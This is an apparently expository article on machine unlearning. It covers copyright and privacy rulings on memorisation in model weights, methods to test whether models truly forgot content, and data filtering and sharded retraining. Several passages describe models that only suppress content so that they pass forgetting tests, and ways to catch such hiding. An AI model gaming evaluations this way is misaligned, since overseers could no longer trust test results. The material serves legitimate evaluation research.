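A regulator that finds unlawful training can impose a fine or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided the order is proportionate. The regulator may take into account that the developer could retrain the model instead. But if the developer can show that the model is now anonymous, the earlier breach should not make its later use unlawful. Developers therefore have a strong reason to show that nobody can get personal data out of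 their models.

### Measuring verbatim memorisation

Much of this depends on *verbatim memorisation*, a model's ability to reproduce a passage from its training data word for word. A common test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage, has it choose the most probable token at each step, and checks whether the next 50 match the original. The share of passages that match is a memorisation rate.

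The yes or no hides how likely the model is to produce the passage in ordinary use, where chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. The chance of getting the whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens. Suppose the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9. It passes the test, because the correct token is always the most probable one, but a random draw reproduces the passage only 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about 0.5%. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

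1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.005 probability of producing the passage, the probability of seeing it at least once in a thousand independent attempts is over 99%. A determined user would almost certainly see the passage, even though a casual user probably never would. The EDPB's phrase "means reasonably likely to be used" matters a great deal because it determines how many attempts count.

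Even 0.5% is far too high to be luck. At an average probability of 0.3 per token, the chance of producing the passage would be less than one in 10²⁶. This inference only holds if the passage is hard to guess, because a model can continue a row of consecutive numbers without having seen it. A match also doesn't prove that the model trained on that particular document, since Liu and colleagues found that near-copies and fragments elsewhere in the data can be enough.

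*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, by Carlini and colleagues (2022), found that memorisation rises with the size of the model, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data and the length of the prompt. A famous song copied on thousands of websites is therefore much more likely to be memorised than an address that appears once. Because a model can memorise one work and not another, a finding about its weights has to be made separately for each work.

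### Whether weights contain a copy

Two courts answered this question differently within a week of each other. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm's summary, GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple requests. The Munich court largely found for GEMA on 11 November 2025. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court was convinced GPT-4 and GPT-4o "reproducibly contained" the lyrics, and that it treated this memorisation as copying under copyright law.

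EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The Munich Regional Court accepted that this exception covers assembling the training data, but not training the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because simple prompts had been enough to produce them (Piracy Monitor, *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*). The court awarded damages and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The order therefore covers the models' weights as well as their answers, and filtering the lyrics out of answers would not satisfy it if the models still held them on German servers. OpenAI has appealed to Munich's higher regional court.

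In the English case, Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. At the end of the trial, Getty dropped its claim about copying during training, but still claimed that Stability had brought an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the UK. The High Court rejected that claim on 4 November 2025. In a passage quoted by IRIS Merlin, a legal database of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge wrote that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are the product of patterns learned in training. An earlier case had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy while it briefly held one. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, the judge found that Stable Diffusion had never held any of the works, and considered it irrelevant that Stability had copied them during training.

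The rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA had evidence about particular lyrics, whereas Getty argued that a model made by copying is an infringing copy as soon as it exists, even if it retains nothing. A court could find without contradiction that one model contains nine songs and another contains none of an agency's photographs. Measurement could show whether a work can be recovered from a model's weights, but a court would still have to decide whether that makes the weights a copy of the work.

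The Munich court returned to that question in July 2026, when GEMA won a case against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG images and MP3 recordings, which also discard detail and still count as copies. It found that Suno had infringed copyright in six songs by copying them for training in the United States, memorising them in a model in Germany and offering the model to the public, and through the model's outputs. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages, and The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* adds that it may no longer produce outputs that closely imitate the songs without permission. The comparison with MP3 is persuasive for a passage that the model can reproduce, but it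 gives no reason to treat the rest of the weights as a copy.

The English position may also change. On 16 December, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same judge allowed Getty to appeal because no court had considered the point before and "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in 2026 to find Stability liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win might still change little in practice. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights entered the UK only in the downloadable version, while the web version ran on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe. Stability had also retired all the models in question by the December decision.

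Developers may have to prevent certain outputs however courts classify model weights. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court.

A developer accused of copying might offer to retrain the model without the work and show that it still produces something similar. Bogen and colleagues warn that this would not prove independent creation, since quotations or adaptations of the work may remain in the data. If the retrained model produced something different, the rights holder could not treat that as proof of copying either, because two models trained on identical data can also answer differently.

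### Orders to destroy a model

US regulators have ordered companies to destroy models without deciding whether the weights contained anyone's data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the photo app company Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos, the facial data it derived without consent, and any face recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

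Lawyers call this remedy *algorithmic disgorgement*. It is meant to deprive a company of what it gained from wrongly obtained data, so the FTC did not need to show that anyone could extract a photo or a child's weight from the models. Both cases concerned data the companies had collected through their own apps. Destroying a general language model because a small part of its web data was unlawful would be much harsher, and in Europe the EDPB's proportionality requirement would weigh against it.

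A private settlement can require a company to delete files without requiring it to change its models. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The agreement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and copies made from them, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence, but not to destroy or retrain a model. Authors can still sue over outputs that infringe their copyright.

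### One request for one address

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data from a model and preventing it from appearing in answers are different goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. Suppose a woman asks a developer to erase her home address. The developer first has to find it in web text, which is not organised by person the way a user database is organised by account. The address may appear in a sports club's newsletter and a planning notice, and may be abbreviated in several ways. Some of these records also concern her husband or the previous owner, so the developer must decide whether they belong in the forget set.

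Deleting records does not change a model that has already learned from them. Retraining the model from scratch without those records removes their influence on the weights. If the developer split the training data into shards beforehand, only the part that learned from the deleted records needs retraining. But the retrained model may still give a woman's correct address if it has read that her husband lives there, or if a user's prompt supplies most of the answer. Bogen and colleagues describe a related case, in which a model infers someone's health from data about similar people and a few personal details in the prompt.

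An output filter can block the address without retraining. But the filter usually needs a record of the address to recognise it, so the developer still stores what the woman asked it to erase. A strict filter would also block the address of a business in the same building, and a loose one might miss the address if a user asked for it one letter at a time.

| Measure | Training files | Weights | Answers |
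|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the records | Address gone where found | Unchanged | Address may appear |
| Deleting and retraining | Address gone where found | No influence from the deleted records | Address less likely, but still possible |
| Filtering the answers | Unchanged | Unchanged | Address blocked where the filter recognises it |

The right measure depends on the complaint. If the woman objects that the developer used her data without consent, a filter does not address her objection, but retraining may, even if the model can still work out where she lives from lawfully used data. If she is hiding from a violent former partner, the model's answers matter most, and she needs the filter even after a perfect deletion. European law has accepted suppression before. In a 2019 case, the EU's highest court required Google to remove links from search results in EU countries, without necessarily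 deleting the underlying data.

To resolve both complaints, a developer would have to delete, retrain and filter, and then find a way to show that the address is gone. The EDPB suggests letting people report the prompts that made a model reveal their data, so the developer can reproduce the problem and try unlearning. For a single address, such a prompt may be the most useful evidence available, though reporting only helps people who have already discovered the leak.

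### Values fall outside these rights

None of these laws gives people a right to remove a value that a model learned from them. The statement that a particular essayist wants to ban cars is personal data because it relates to an identifiable person, but a model's own tendency to favour a ban does not identify anyone. Copyright protects the wording of the forty essays but not the ideas or facts in them, so it gives the essayist no claim to the opinion. Similarly, a rater may be able to have individual ratings erased but cannot demand that the model lose the preference those ratings helped to form.

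An order like the one against Everalbum would destroy a value the model had learned, but only as a side effect of destroying the model. A replacement trained on the same public debate would probably learn it again.

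## Testing whether a model has forgotten

A regulator needs evidence to judge whether a model still holds someone's address, and a developer needs it to judge whether an attempt to train out a political leaning has worked. It makes sense to choose the tests before the removal method, because a method can do well on one test and fail another. An assessor can start with tests that use only the model's answers, which take less work, and then move on to tests that require its weights.

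### Suppression, weakening and removal

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of forgetting. Under *suppression*, the model no longer shows the content, but its weights still hold it. Under *weakening*, the internal traces of the content have also faded, but some remain. *Removal* makes the model equivalent to a clean model. None of the methods in the survey, which covers research up to mid-2026, reliably achieves removal.

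| State | Answers | Internal activations | Retraining on related examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Content absent | Content readable | Content returns quickly |
| Weakening | Content absent | Content faint or unreadable | Content returns faster than a clean model learns it |
| Removal | Like a clean model's | Like a clean model's | Like a clean model's |

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal more exactly. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Had it begun in 1949, the model would have learned a different date. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody can tell from the resulting weights which of the two dates the model once knew. In symbols, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the correct answer, Y, is zero:

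I(U(θ); Y) = 0

By this standard, a model that carefully avoids saying "1948" still holds the fact, because the avoidance points to 1948.

How thoroughly a model must forget depends on the purpose. Shankar and colleagues think suppression is enough to stop people extracting copyrighted text, but that a model's knowledge of personal data should be weakened and dangerous knowledge removed. A court may ask for more than suppression, as the Munich judges did when they considered what OpenAI's weights contained.

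### Direct questions

The simplest test is to ask the model directly for the content it was meant to forget. A widely used benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set, have it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors, and then ask it about those authors. They can also make a clean model by fine-tuning another copy without the forgotten authors.

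TOFU's main score, *forget quality*, depends on this clean model. For each question, researchers compute a ratio between the probability of the correct answer and the probabilities of wrong ones. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in the unlearned model and the clean one. *Position* (2026) notes that several later studies leave out the clean model and count unlearning as a success if the model fails to reproduce the answer. By that standard, a model that refused every question would pass. The original score is also weak when only two authors are forgotten, because they provide just 40 questions and the statistical test can then detect only large differences.

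A pass on direct questions shows that someone who asks in the expected words will probably not get the answer.

### Rephrased and translated questions

Small changes to the prompt can undo that result. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that rephrasing a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. *ShadowBench* (2026) uses indirect questions that do not rely on the target's name. After three kinds of unlearning, a Qwen model still answered 58–69% of them correctly, compared with 100% before.

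*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty et al., 2026) compared four unlearning methods under eight styles of questioning, including role play, claims of authority and half-finished encyclopedia entries. Another model wrote the prompts and revised the ones that failed. The four unlearned models had forget-quality scores of 0.77 to 1.00, where 1 is best, yet 72.8–84.3% of their answers counted as leaks, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

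These leak rates probably overstate how much knowledge survived. A language model judged the answers, and it agreed with a human on seven of the ten that were checked. One answer it counted as a leak said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, although the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. The researchers' main example of a leak is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a clean model could guess from the name. They give no leak rate for a clean model, so it is unclear how many of the leaks were guesses.

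When they asked the same models plain questions in seven other languages, only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks. They scored these answers by counting overlapping words instead of using the judge, so this figure isn't comparable with the others. If the reference answers were in English, the count would miss many correct answers in other scripts, and it found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. Studies that Qiu and colleagues reviewed found that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, so translated questions are still worth asking.

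Passing at this level shows that the model's forgetting extends beyond the wording used in unlearning, at least to the wordings and languages the assessor tried.

### Many samples

As with verbatim passages, a leak that is unlikely in any single answer becomes likely over many randomly sampled answers. If each answer has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 100 independent answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

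Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, built a measure on this idea. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers to the same question. If a leak scores 1 and anything else 0, this is the chance that at least one of the k answers leaks. The researchers generate n = 200 answers to a question, count the number c that leak, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers contain a leak:

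1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 4 leaks among 200 answers, for example, 4% of all pairs contain a leak. Using every possible group gives a steadier estimate than drawing k answers once.

The researchers tested a small Llama model that had unlearned some of the TOFU authors. One of the methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely than they were in the original model. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly looks for answers that still leak and adds them to the forget set.

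| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@8 | Leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Clean model | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but the clean model's results support a milder conclusion. The clean model had never seen the answers and still produced 62.2% of them within 128 attempts, about 12 percentage points fewer than the NPO model. It also guessed correctly in a test on news articles. When asked what number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, it gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts.

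Leaks are also unevenly spread across questions. If NPO leaked 20.6% of the time on every question, 128 answers would make a leak almost certain on all of them. The actual figure was 74.5%, so some questions leak often and others hardly ever, and an assessor should look at results for each question as well as the average. Sampling settings also matter, because further answers revealed little more when the model could choose only from its most probable tokens.

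If a model passes, repeated asking under the settings tested draws out no more of the answers than it would from a clean model. RULE's leak rate is far below the clean model's. This is useful if the only aim is to keep the answers from appearing, but a model that had never learned them would guess right more often.

### Probabilities and activations

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested whether a model had undergone unlearning by checking for unusually low probabilities on the correct answers. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 and a Qwen model, the birthplaces of 108 invented people and then had them unlearn 48. The clean version of GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about 1 in 8,000. After unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO), the average was between −33 and −36, which is less than 1 in 100 trillion. Part of this fall was general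 damage, since the correct cities also became less likely for people no model had learned about. The probabilities of the forgotten cities fell further, by a factor of roughly 2,400 to 16,000. The same test flagged every unlearned model in the study. It requires only the model's probabilities and a clean model for comparison.

Low probabilities can even reveal the fact. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) had a model memorise the birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number of 400 invented people, then tried five unlearning methods. After one of them, the model wrote nonsense when asked for a postcode and got a perfect forgetting score. But it nearly always assigned the correct letter or digit the lowest probability of all the possible ones, so picking the least likely character each time recovered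 about 97% of the postcode characters. The same method did no better than chance on the clean model. Only five people's postcodes were in the forget set, so this contrast matters more than the exact figure.

Another method taught the model to reply "I don't know". Its forgetting score for birth years dropped from 82% to 3% when the researchers limited the model's answers to plausible years. NPO did better in these tests, though a wider search still found traces of the information it was meant to remove.

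A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict a fact, such as a city of birth, from the model's activations while the model processes a person's name. Kaleem tested each probe only on people who were not in its training data, so that it could not score well by memorising who came from where.

To test whether probes are reliable, Kaleem made models hide facts by freezing the lower layers, which encoded the birthplaces, and training the upper layers not to produce them. Kaleem then scored how well each test separated these models from a clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Direct and rephrased questions scored 0.51–0.58, and probes scored 0.81–0.91. If a model passes the probes, this kind of suppression is therefore unlikely, but its weights may still hold the content in a form that a probe can't read.

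### The relearning test

In a relearning test, assessors retrain the model a little and see whether the content comes back. Deeb and Roger's version has three steps:

1. Collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events, and train the model to forget them all.
2. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts, which in this study were 628 multiple-choice questions.
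3. Test it on the remaining 157 questions.

One way to test whether a model has forgotten the dates of a set of events is to retrain it on four-fifths of them and ask it for the rest. The date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so if the facts are gone, the model can only guess at the last fifth. If it has merely learned not to give the dates, retraining on some of them may lead it to give the others too.

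Deeb and Roger define the *recovery rate* as the unlearned model's accuracy on the last fifth divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts that an 8-billion-weight Llama model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried. They concluded that the methods had hidden most of the information rather than removing it.

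The 88% can include correct guesses, so it is not the share of facts that came back. Suppose that after identical retraining the original model scores 80%, the unlearned model 72% and a clean model 30%. The unlearned model's recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%, but the clean model, which had nothing to recover, would also get 30/80, or 38%. Subtracting the clean model's score from the other two gives the unlearned model a recovery rate of (72 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 84%.

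This correction matters for Deeb and Roger's second result, in which they fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people and then had it unlearn them. A model that had never learned these birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. For two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so the model may have recovered almost none of what it had unlearned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining, which makes them easier to remove. Models also learn about TOFU's fictional authors through fine-tuning, so the benchmark may make an unlearning method look better than it would on facts from pretraining.

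The test can detect quite selective hiding. Deeb and Roger built a model that withheld some people's birthdays but still gave others'. Its accuracy on the withheld birthdays had fallen from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. They warn that the test could miss facts if each one were hidden in a different place. If a model passes, this retraining brought back no more than a clean model would have learned or guessed, which is strong evidence of removal but not proof.

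### Which text brings content back

Later studies found that the choice of retraining text strongly affects the result. Doshi and Stickland restored nearly all of a model's lost performance by training it on unrelated data. In the BLUR benchmark, text on the forgotten topic seemed to work best, but the larger datasets also received more training steps. When *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) equalised the steps, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

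The researchers suspected that sentence form mattered more than topic in recovering forgotten answers. To test this, they had a Llama model unlearn ten TOFU authors and then retrained it on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked about the same authors but never for their full names. The second asked for the full names of other authors, in much the same words as the forgotten questions. They counted a recovery only if the model then gave a forgotten author's exact full name.

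Retraining on the second set consistently recovered more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the forgotten answers less likely, retraining on the first set recovered no names, while retraining on the second recovered some within a few steps. A typical forgotten answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in…" and gives the name only in its last few words. Unlearning had suppressed this stock phrase more than the name. Retraining on other authors restored the phrase, and the name came back with it.

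When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, no names returned after 50 unlearning steps. The model's average score on the authors it was supposed to retain also rose from 0.16 to 0.31. Assessors should therefore retrain on text that resembles the forgotten examples in form, because a model that resists retraining on other text may still fail this test.

Probes and relearning tests can give conflicting results, as they did on Kaleem's models. The table uses the same scale as before, where 0.5 means that a test cannot distinguish the model from a clean one. RMU is an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations when the model reads material it is meant to forget.

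| Test | Facts hidden by design | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |

The probes detected little or no trace of the birthplaces after NPO and RMU, but the models relearned them faster than a clean model learned them. This makes it more likely that the methods weakened the knowledge than that they removed it. The evidence is stronger for RMU than for NPO, because 0.58 is close to chance with only 48 people and Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one clean model.

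### False alarms

A test raises a false alarm when the model gives the right answer without having retained it. This can happen when the model learns the answer during the test. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so it could not have already learned the answers. It became significantly better at questions they had held back, although each question should have been independent of the others. The benchmark evidently contains patterns that help a model guess. A relearning test on TOFU would count this improvement as recovered knowledge.

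A prompt can also give a model information it lacks. Some assessors use a program to search for a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculated that one such string, 100 tokens long, could carry about 1,500 bits of information, while the correct answers it produced on a test of nearly 1,300 questions amounted to about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore have contained the answers. To test whether this can happen, they optimised a string on a model that had memorised the test. Adding this string to the questions raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

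The other cause is that the model infers the answer from what it was allowed to keep, as with the author whose surname suggests Kuwait. To control for both causes, the assessor runs the same test on a clean model, with the same prompts, number of answers and retraining, and counts only the difference between the two models' results. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) does this for models that handle images as well as text, giving both models the same target data and training budget.

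Assessors seldom have a clean version of a large model, so Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tried to certify unlearning without one. Their procedure certified a result in a third of the experimental settings and gave no verdict in the rest. Deliberately suppressing the answers also defeated their tests in a quarter of the settings. Assessors can instead create a clean model, as TOFU does, by fine-tuning one copy on invented facts and another without them. However, success at unlearning invented facts may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining.

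### False passes

A damaged model can pass a forgetting test because it no longer answers anything properly. On one benchmark, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that NPO had left a model writing gibberish, which gave it a perfect leak score of zero. In *ShadowBench*, a Llama model's accuracy fell from 100% to 35–40% on the indirect questions and from 100% to 37–52% on the benchmark's sanity check. The Qwen model did better on the indirect questions but still scored 74–77% on the sanity check, which suggests that the Llama model's lower score on the indirect questions reflects damage rather than better forgetting.

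As a control, testers ask about things the model should have kept, including people and topics close to the forgotten ones. Kaleem compared methods only at points where the model still had at least 80% of its original accuracy on retained facts and its prediction of ordinary sentences had worsened by no more than a fifth. The gradient difference method never made the model forget enough while staying within these limits, and NPO met them reliably on the Qwen model only after Kaleem relaxed the limit on sentence prediction.

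A model can also pass a forgetting test because it never knew the content. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites research showing that benchmarks become unreliable when a model has barely memorised the content it is meant to forget. The assessor should therefore ask the original model every question first.

The answer format can make a model seem to know less or more than it does. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, an unlearned model picked the right letter on 53.9% of multiple-choice questions but wrote the right answer in its own words on only 26.3%. They recommend reporting results for several formats, including the ones people will use.

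### Testing for a value

These experiments all concern facts. Values are harder to test because Deeb and Roger's method needs items that can't be inferred from one another, and answers to questions about a car ban all reflect the same stance. Retraining on supportive answers to half the questions would lead almost any model to support the ban when answering the other half. An assessor could instead take the unlearned model and one that never learned the value, retrain both on the same few supportive answers, and compare how quickly their support rises. If the unlearned model's support rises much faster, the model has probably kept some of its old leaning.

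The clean model's answers are also the target for the direct questions. If a model trained without the essayist's forty essays would support a car ban 55% of the time, an unlearned model that never supports one does not match it. A test that treats fewer supportive answers as better would still give that unlearned model a perfect score.

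## Leaving data out: filtering, retraining and sharded training

The surest way to keep a model from learning unwanted data is to train it without that data. A developer who knows what to leave out can filter it before training. One who finds out later, for example when the essayist asks for the forty essays to be removed, has to delete them and pay to train the model again. In both cases, the developer has to find every copy and excerpt. If the essays appear in 1,000 places and a search finds 98% of them, the new model will still learn from the other 20.

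### Filtering whole documents

A filter for pretraining data has to process hundreds of millions of documents, so it must use little compute on each one, and such filters make mistakes. A filter's *recall* is the share of unwanted documents it catches, and its *precision* is the share of flagged documents that are unwanted.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model draw up a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject, and their filter flagged any document containing at least two of them. On the harder of two test sets, the filter caught 98% of the documents it should have, but 56% of those it flagged were harmless (a precision of 44%). It removed about 35 million of the 410 million documents in the pretraining data, or over 8%.

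A second, slower classifier can read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. In the last part of base training, this reduced the share of removed documents from 9.4% to 5.0%. Using both filters throughout would add less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered and unfiltered data. On multiple-choice questions chosen to be hard to guess, filtering with the word list lowered accuracy from 43% to 35%, where guessing would give 25%. When the models judged each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Average scores on general tests fell by less than one percentage point. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on papers about the removed subject, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training had. They could still use the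 information if the prompt included it.

This success may not extend to values. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models that had seen the harmful text. The experiment by Tice and colleagues is a partial exception, since removing most discussion of AI made base models choose misaligned actions less often. But that filter removed a whole topic, including favourable portrayals of AI. Removing most discussion of cars to get rid of a model's opinion on a car ban would also remove much of the model's knowledge of traffic.

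### Filtering single tokens

If one sentence in a long farming magazine article mentions salmonella, a document filter must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from a model while keeping its knowledge of biology.

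They first used a sparse autoencoder to find tokens that activated medical features. Running it on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security. They then tried two ways of leaving out the flagged tokens. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them, but this leaves gaps in the text.

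When both methods produced the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed the models' predictions of biology text less than document filtering did. This advantage grew with model size. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, removing tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for document filtering. The model scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token removal slightly lowered its biology score but did not lower its scores in other subjects.

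The classifier needs only a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining. But when Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more tokens, which catches more of the medical text but also discards more of the rest. In their tests, this loss did less harm to larger models. Developers can also respond to labelling errors by confining the unwanted knowledge to certain weights during training, an approach that *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares with filtering. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

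Filtering can also be combined with suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. Models with about 1 billion weights needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering, 0.23 million after token filtering and 2.09 million with suppression.

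Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The low figure for filtering doesn't necessarily contradict O'Brien and colleagues' results, because the two studies measured different things. Predicting medical papers well depends partly on their style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts. Suppression is also unsuitable for a deletion request, because it trains the model on the documents that someone wants left out.

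### Sharded training

Retraining a whole model for each request is slow and expensive, and legal deadlines may be shorter than the training run. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed limiting in advance how far any example's influence can spread. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data at random into parts called shards, with each example in only one shard.
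2. Train a separate model on each shard, and never let the models exchange anything.
3. Divide each shard into slices. Train its model on the first slice and save a checkpoint, then train on the first two slices and save another, and so on until the model has used the whole shard.
4. To answer a question, ask all the models and take a majority vote, or average their probabilities.
5. To delete an example, find its shard and slice and erase it. Go back to the last checkpoint saved before that slice, and repeat the training from there.

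Suppose one of the essays is in slice 7 of a shard with ten slices. The developer reloads the checkpoint saved after slice 6 and repeats the last four rounds of training. These are the longest rounds, because each uses all the slices so far, and they make up 34/55, or 62%, of the work for the shard. An essay in the last slice would require repeating only 18% of the work, but the average across all ten slices is 70%. Adding more slices never brings this average below two thirds, so slicing speeds up retraining by at most 1.5 times on average. It also requires storing a checkpoint for every slice.

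Most of the saving comes from the shards. With 20 of them, one request means retraining one model, or 5% of the system, even without slices. If ten requests arrive together, each shard has a 0.95 chance of escaping any one of them and a 0.95¹⁰ chance of escaping them all. The expected share of shards to retrain is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or about eight of the 20. Handling the ten requests one at a time would take ten retrainings of 5% each, for a total of 50%, so waiting saves some work but delays the first applicant.

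| Random deletions handled together | Average share of 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 40 | 87% |
| 60 | 95% |

If the essayist's forty essays were scattered at random, a single request to delete them would affect about 17 of the 20 shards. The developer could avoid this by keeping each author's work in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping data from people who are likely to ask for deletion, but they caution that this could make the system less fair, since those people may come disproportionately from groups that the models already disadvantage.

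According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee also holds only if people's deletion requests do not depend on what the system has shown them. People who find their data in a chatbot's answers will often make requests that break this condition. If everyone whose address the system reveals asks for deletion, for example, the remaining data depend on how the first training run happened to turn out, and the models that are not retrained may differ from those a fresh run would produce. To handle such requests, the paper modifies the method to draw the shards independently of one another.

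### Why sharding weakens a language model

Each model in a sharded system learns from only part of the data, which can reduce accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues found that using 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on simple tasks, such as recognising the digits in house numbers. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the system's five best guesses) fell by an average of 16 percentage points, from about 93%.

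A language model has much more to learn, and many facts appear in only a few documents. Suppose one of 20 models was trained on a document about a village's mayor and gives the right name a probability of 0.9, while the other 19 give it 0.01. The average is about 0.05, so the system will rarely produce the name. Sharding also separates facts that need to be combined. If one shard contains the sentence about Carlos going to Susan's party and another the sentence about Susan living in Philadelphia, no model can infer where Carlos will be. Every answer also requires running 20 models instead of one.

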